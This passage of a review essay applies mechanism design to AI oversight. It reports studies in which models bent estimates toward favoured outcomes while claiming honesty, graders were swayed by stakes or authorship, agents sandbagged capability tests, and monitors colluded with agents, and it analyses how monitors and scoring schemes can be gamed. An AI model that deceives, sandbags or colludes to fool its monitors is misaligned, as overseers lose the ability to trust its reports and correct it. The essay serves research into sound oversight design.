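Researchers could test this more clearly by telling some graders that a low score leads to the other model's shutdown and others that a high score does. If graders try to protect the other model, the two groups' verdicts should move in opposite directions. If they just become more agreeable when the stakes seem high, both groups should become more lenient.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reversal for numerical estimates. They asked models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that an answer above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the other way round. A model unaffected by this information would give the answer that helped the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6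 about 58%. Claude often asserted in its reasoning that its estimate was honest while revising it in the direction that helped the good cause. Models therefore do bend judgements to bring about consequences they favour, though these answers did not affect what happened to any model.

Whether models favour good outcomes for other models is a separate question. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines how five models treated other models in seven settings. When a reviewer insulted a subagent under their authority, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted it in 43% of cases. They supported a struggling peer in only 14% of cases. Being responsible for another model may therefore encourage sympathy, although the two settings also differed in other ways.

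Sympathy of this kind does not necessarily lead to false verdicts. Cassel and colleagues note that no one has established a link between sympathy and collusion in current models. They also warn that seemingly considerate behaviour may come from a general aversion to anything resembling harm. A grader with that aversion might also spare a human employee, as models did in the replication of the peer-preservation experiments.

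A grader's judgment may also depend on whose work it thinks it is judging. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate identical outputs as more correct and less harmful when the outputs appear to be their own, and that longer reasoning does not reliably help. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, two coding agents chose the best of four answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled as the work of different models. Both agents preferred answers attributed to more capable models and, to a lesser extent, to their own company's models. They showed these preferences even though their choices had no consequences, so a test of whether the stakes make a grader lenient has to keep the apparent author constant while changing the stakes.

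In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the researchers wrote the notices, so the graded models did nothing to cause the leniency. The leniency is therefore a bias and not yet capture. It could still weaken oversight, as happens in Mookherjee and colleagues' model when the supervisor cares about the agent.

Withholding information is a more promising remedy. When Betley and colleagues told the coding agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, both agents stopped favouring particular models. A general request to load only what a fair assessment needed worked for Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex. A designer can also leave the consequences of a grade out of the grader's instructions, though a grader with information about how developers use such grades may still infer those consequences.

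## A mechanism for a monitor whose bias is unknown

Hiding the stakes from a grader, or the names of the models it grades, works only against biases the designer has already identified. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how a designer should use an overseer whose bias is unknown. In their example, a human designer uses a weak monitor to oversee a stronger AI agent. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the human can get exactly the action they want without knowing the monitor's bias.

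Suppose the agent decides how much computing capacity a company buys. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 unit, and only the agent learns it. If the agent buys an amount a:

- the human loses (a − θ)²
- the agent loses (a − θ − b)²
- the monitor loses (a − θ − w)²

The agent would like to buy b more than the company needs, and the monitor would like it to buy w more. Losses are squared, so doubling an error quadruples the loss. The monitor learns b exactly, perhaps by reading the agent's reasoning, but it does not learn θ.

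The monitor in this example is biased from the start, but the result would also hold if agents had caused the bias, provided the human knows how large it could be.

### Three kinds of authority

Bergemann and colleagues first suppose that the human knows the monitor's bias and compare three kinds of authority the monitor could have. Let the agent's bias be 0.3 and the monitor's 0.1.

When the agent needs permission, the monitor either approves it, and the agent chooses how much to buy, or rejects it, and the company buys 0.5 units. An approved agent buys 0.3 too much, so the human loses 0.3² = 0.09. If the monitor rejects the agent, the human loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083, because 0.5 is rarely the right amount. An unbiased monitor would therefore reject this agent. The biased monitor approves it, because the agent buys only 0.2 more than the monitor's ideal amount.

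With delegation, the monitor decides which amounts the agent may buy. An unbiased monitor would set a limit of 0.7, but this one sets 0.9. The agent buys 0.3 too much whenever θ is below 0.6, and buys 0.9 otherwise. If d = b − w is between 0 and 0.5, the human loses

d² − (4/3)d³ + 2wd(1 − 2d) + w²

which is about 0.063 in this case.

With reward setting, the monitor charges the agent a fee of 2(b − w), or 0.4, for each unit. The fee reduces the agent's purchase by 0.2, so it buys θ + 0.1, which is the amount the monitor wants. The human loses w², or 0.01, whatever the agent's bias.

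| Monitor's authority | Human's loss, unbiased monitor | Human's loss, monitor with bias 0.1 | Cost of the monitor's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.007 |
| Delegation | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Reward setting | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more authority does more damage through its own bias, but it also corrects more of the agent's bias. The second effect is larger in this case, so the human should let the monitor set rewards. If the agent were unbiased, the human would lose nothing with permission, 0.003 with delegation and 0.01 with reward setting, because the monitor would use its authority to make the unbiased agent buy too much. If the agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3, then by these formulas permission is best when the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, delegation is best between 9% and 12%, and reward setting is best above that.

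The human could also do without a monitor and set one purchase limit for an agent of unknown bias, as in another of the paper's examples. If biases of 0 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best limit is about 0.79 and the human loses 0.030. With a monitor whose bias is 0.1, the human would lose 0.045 with permission and 0.033 with delegation. The paper does not make this comparison, but its formulas imply that this monitor, with either power, would be worse than no monitor.

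### A menu that makes honesty the best choice

Bergemann and colleagues then restrict the rewards the monitor can set. The human writes a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have, and the monitor picks one. The human knows only that the monitor's bias is at most W in either direction.

Each schedule allows any purchase from 0 to 1 and two extreme actions, A and 1 − A. It forbids everything else. A has to be larger than

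1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

If W is 0.1, this is about 1.56, so the human could choose A = 1.8. The extreme actions are then buying 1.8 units, far more than the company could need, and selling 0.8 units of its existing capacity. The schedule for an agent with bias B sets a fee of 2B per unit and a bonus of (A − 1)², or 0.64, for either extreme action.

Suppose again that the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1.

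1. If the monitor honestly picks the schedule for a bias of 0.3, the fee is 0.6 per unit. This cancels the agent's bias, and it buys θ.
2. The bonus does not tempt this agent. Buying 1.8 would put it at least 0.8 away from θ, and the squared error would be at least 0.64, which uses up the bonus.
3. If the monitor picks the schedule for a bias of 0.2, the fee is too small and the agent still wants to buy 0.1 too much. When θ is below 0.9, it buys θ + 0.1, which is the monitor's favourite outcome.
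4. When θ is above 0.9, the agent wants more than 1 unit. It is now close enough to 1.8 for the bonus to outweigh the error, so it buys 1.8.

The monitor does not know in advance whether θ will be above 0.9. Its average loss is 0.01 if it reports the agent's bias honestly and about 0.056 if it understates the bias by 0.1. Understating it by even 0.01 raises the loss to 0.013. A monitor that wants the agent to buy too little would overstate the bias instead, but the other extreme action deters that.

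Honesty is therefore the monitor's only best choice, and buying θ is the agent's only best response, except in the negligible cases where θ is exactly 0 or 1. The human loses nothing, and no one takes an extreme action.

### What the monitor has to know, and what it must not know

Bergemann and colleagues do not work out what happens when these assumptions fail. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, change one assumption at a time in the same example.

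An honest monitor can trigger the extreme actions by mistake. If it misreads the agent's bias by 0.1 in either direction, the human loses about 0.081, almost as much as if the company always bought 0.5. With the fee alone, the human would lose 0.01 from the same mistake. A biased monitor that knows its readings are imprecise would also stop reporting them honestly. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 loses 0.010 if it overstates the agent's bias by 0.01, but only 0.003 if it understates it by the same amount, so it would report too low.

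Protecting against a larger possible bias increases the loss from mistakes. If W is 1 instead of 0.1, A has to be above 3.73. With A = 3.8, the human would lose about 0.82 if the agent's bias were misread by 0.1.

The monitor must also not know θ. If it knew that the company needed 0.5 units, it could understate the agent's bias by 0.1 with no risk that the agent would buy 1.8. A monitor that always knew θ would get what it wanted most of the time, and the human would lose about 0.009, nearly as much as with unrestricted reward setting. Making the monitor better at the agent's task could therefore make it less trustworthy under this menu.

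The monitor in the example learns the agent's bias without effort. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designs a contract for monitors whose observations are private and require effort, and identifies when such a contract can give them the right incentives.

### Rewards and commitment

The schedules forbid some actions with an infinite penalty, which no training program can impose, but the example needs only the fee and a bonus of 0.64. Without the penalty, an agent that wants between 1 and 2.6 units still prefers 1.8 units with the bonus to buying its favourite amount without the bonus, and an agent that wants more than 2.6 would buy an amount the monitor dislikes.

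It is harder to know how much the agent cares about rewards compared with its own aims, and no one currently knows this for language models. If the agent is unbiased and the monitor says so, but the agent cares half as much about buying the right amount as the human assumed, the bonus is too tempting and the agent takes an extreme action about two thirds of the time. If the agent cares twice as much as assumed, it will buy 1.8 units only when it wants more than 1.2, so a monitor can safely leave it with a bias of 0.1.

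The human also has to let the agent buy 1.8 units if it chooses to, even though a sensible manager would want to cancel the order. If the monitor expects the human to cancel it and buy 1 unit instead, understating the agent's bias is safe again and the human loses about 0.009. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to the menu, but acknowledge that in practice a designer might revise it after seeing what agents do. A controller that keeps changing the rewards during training, like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, doesn't satisfy the commitment assumption.

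### Side deals between monitor and agent

The result does not generally hold when parties collude. Bergemann and colleagues show that honesty is best for each party acting alone, and leave deterring collusion to future work. The deals below extend their example and assume that both parties measure gains in the same units and can pay each other.

If the monitor understates the agent's bias by 0.1, the agent gains about 0.118, mostly because the fee is lower, and the monitor loses 0.046. The agent can profitably pay the monitor to lie if more than about 39% of the payment reaches the monitor, according to the condition for preventing deals in Tirole's model.

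The human can prevent this deal by refunding each schedule's average fee, which is 0.3 for a bias of 0.3 and 0.2 for a bias of 0.2. The refund doesn't depend on what the agent buys, so it doesn't change the agent's purchases. The agent's gain from the lie falls to 0.018, which is too little to compensate the monitor.

A payment from the monitor to the agent is harder to stop. Suppose the monitor picks the honest schedule and pays the agent to buy 0.05 more than the company needs. The agent loses only 0.05² = 0.0025, because a small move away from its best choice barely lowers its payoff. The monitor gains 0.0075, so both can benefit from the deal, and the refund doesn't affect it. Because the monitor can't see θ, it can't tell from a single purchase whether the agent kept its side of the deal. Over many purchases, however, it could check whether the average was closer to 0.55 than 0.5.

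A monitor that knows the agent's bias exactly is useful when it acts alone, but that knowledge can make it easier for the two to collude. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) studies a supervisor who learns something about an agent's costs. If the supervisor knows the costs exactly, the two act as a single party and the supervisor's information is worthless to the designer. The information is also worthless if it reveals nothing about the costs, so the designer does best with a partly informed supervisor.

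Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, show that a designer can prevent collusion even with a fully informed supervisor. The designer draws the payments at random and tells only the supervisor what they are. Like someone buying a used car from a seller who knows its faults, the agent has to suspect that the supervisor is willing to make a side deal only because the terms are bad for the agent, so no deal takes place. Their proof assumes a supervisor who cares only about pay, so it does not cover the biased monitor, which also cares about what the agent buys.

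### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

A designer can also test an agent and set its limits directly. AI companies' safety policies similarly require stricter safeguards for models that show dangerous capabilities. This gives a model a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, an agent can pretend that it can't solve hard problems, but it can't pass a test that requires solving them unless it has that ability. This assumption is more restrictive than Birmpas and colleagues' model, in which a follower can imitate any payoffs.

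Whether testing helps then depends on how ability and bias are related. Suppose a weaker agent can buy at most 0.8 units and a stronger one at most 1. The human's preferred limit for an agent with bias b is 1 − b.

| | Weaker agent's bias | Stronger agent's bias | Human's preferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Stronger agent more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 |

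In the first row, the stronger agent gets more freedom by showing what it can do, which the weaker one cannot copy. The human does as well as if they knew both biases. In the second row, the human would let the weaker agent buy all it can, so the stronger agent would fail the test on purpose to get a limit of 0.8. The test is then useless, and the human should set the same limit for both agents, about 0.71 if the two types are equally common.

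A developer would need to know which row describes its models before relying on their scores. If more capable models are also more biased, a rule that loosens restrictions for models with low scores would reward the models it is meant to restrain.

### Peer scoring

A designer can also use agents to check one another. In peer scoring, an agent's reward depends on how well its report fits with other agents' reports, so the designer does not need to know the right answer.

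Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the state is 1, both agents see the signal H. If it is 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. An agent that sees H should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw H too, and an agent that sees L knows that the other saw H. The designer scores each agent as follows:

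| Agent's own report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that sees L earns 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by lying. The designer also cancels whatever the agents would gain from the actions themselves and allows only the desired actions.

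This approach may need very large rewards, because the score can separate two kinds of agent only if they have different beliefs about the other agents. If an agent could gain a benefit of 1 by lying, multiplying the scores by 4.5 would be enough to offset that benefit with the beliefs in this example. If the two beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the multiplier would have to be 5,000.

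Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, neither can do better by changing its report alone, but the designer learns nothing from the reports. The agents would do better still by agreeing to always report H. Each would earn 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 if both were honest, although each would be tempted to break the agreement. These two cases follow from the table of scores but are not in the paper.

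*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer scoring on language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after reading model B's answer. Model B's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If B's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, B scores log 2, or about 0.69.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary language model judges did worse than guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer scoring still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

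Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. If prior beliefs differ, the result holds only approximately and requires large and varied groups of models and experts. The proof concerns whether models report what they believe, not whether those beliefs are true. If several models share a misconception, a false answer from one can predict the others' answers very well.

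### Coupled rewards

In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, each agent's reward depends on what the other does. The human needs to know how the two agents' biases are related, but not how large they are.

In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite. Suppose two agents each buy for their own department, and both departments need the same amount. One agent wants to buy 0.2 too much and the other 0.2 too little. The human charges both agents 4.5 times the square of the difference between their purchases. This moves their purchases closer together, so that one agent buys only 0.02 too much and the other only 0.02 too little. A higher charge would bring them even closer.

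The method fails if the human is wrong about how the biases are related. If both agents want to buy 0.2 too much, they already agree, so they pay no charge and both do so. The danger is greatest with copies of one model, which are likely to share a bias. Bergemann and colleagues recognise that real biases may not follow a known pattern, and leave open how to design rewards for that case.

### The case for a wider research programme

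These examples begin to answer a call that Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar made in January 2026 in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that economists' theory of delegation applies whenever an AI system hands tasks to other AI systems that know things it does not and whose goals may conflict with its own.

Agents have private information because each works with its own prompt, tools and intermediate results. A supervising model can't read everything its agents have read, since its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) is limited. If it did, there would be little point in delegating. It also can't reliably interpret another model's internal calculations.

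Rauba and colleagues use two standard categories from economics to describe scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Hidden action is when an agent misbehaves now and conceals it, like an employee who shirks. Hidden information is when an agent behaves well until it has gained trust, like a car seller who conceals a fault before the sale. Monitoring and pay for results address hidden action, but hidden information requires tests that agents with different goals will answer differently.

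Language models may not maximise utility as the theory assumes. Rauba and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that developers train the models to optimise objectives. But a model trained on one objective may pursue another. The theory can allow for unknown goals, as Bergemann and colleagues do with unknown biases, but its predictions still depend on the agent pursuing those goals consistently.

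Rauba and colleagues propose research on contracts that lead agents to reveal their abilities, audits triggered by unusual behaviour, reputation systems, tournaments and internal prediction markets. They report no experiments, and their basic model has only two levels, with the supervising AI as the principal. It lacks the third level in Tirole's model, so it cannot describe a supervisor captured by its agents.
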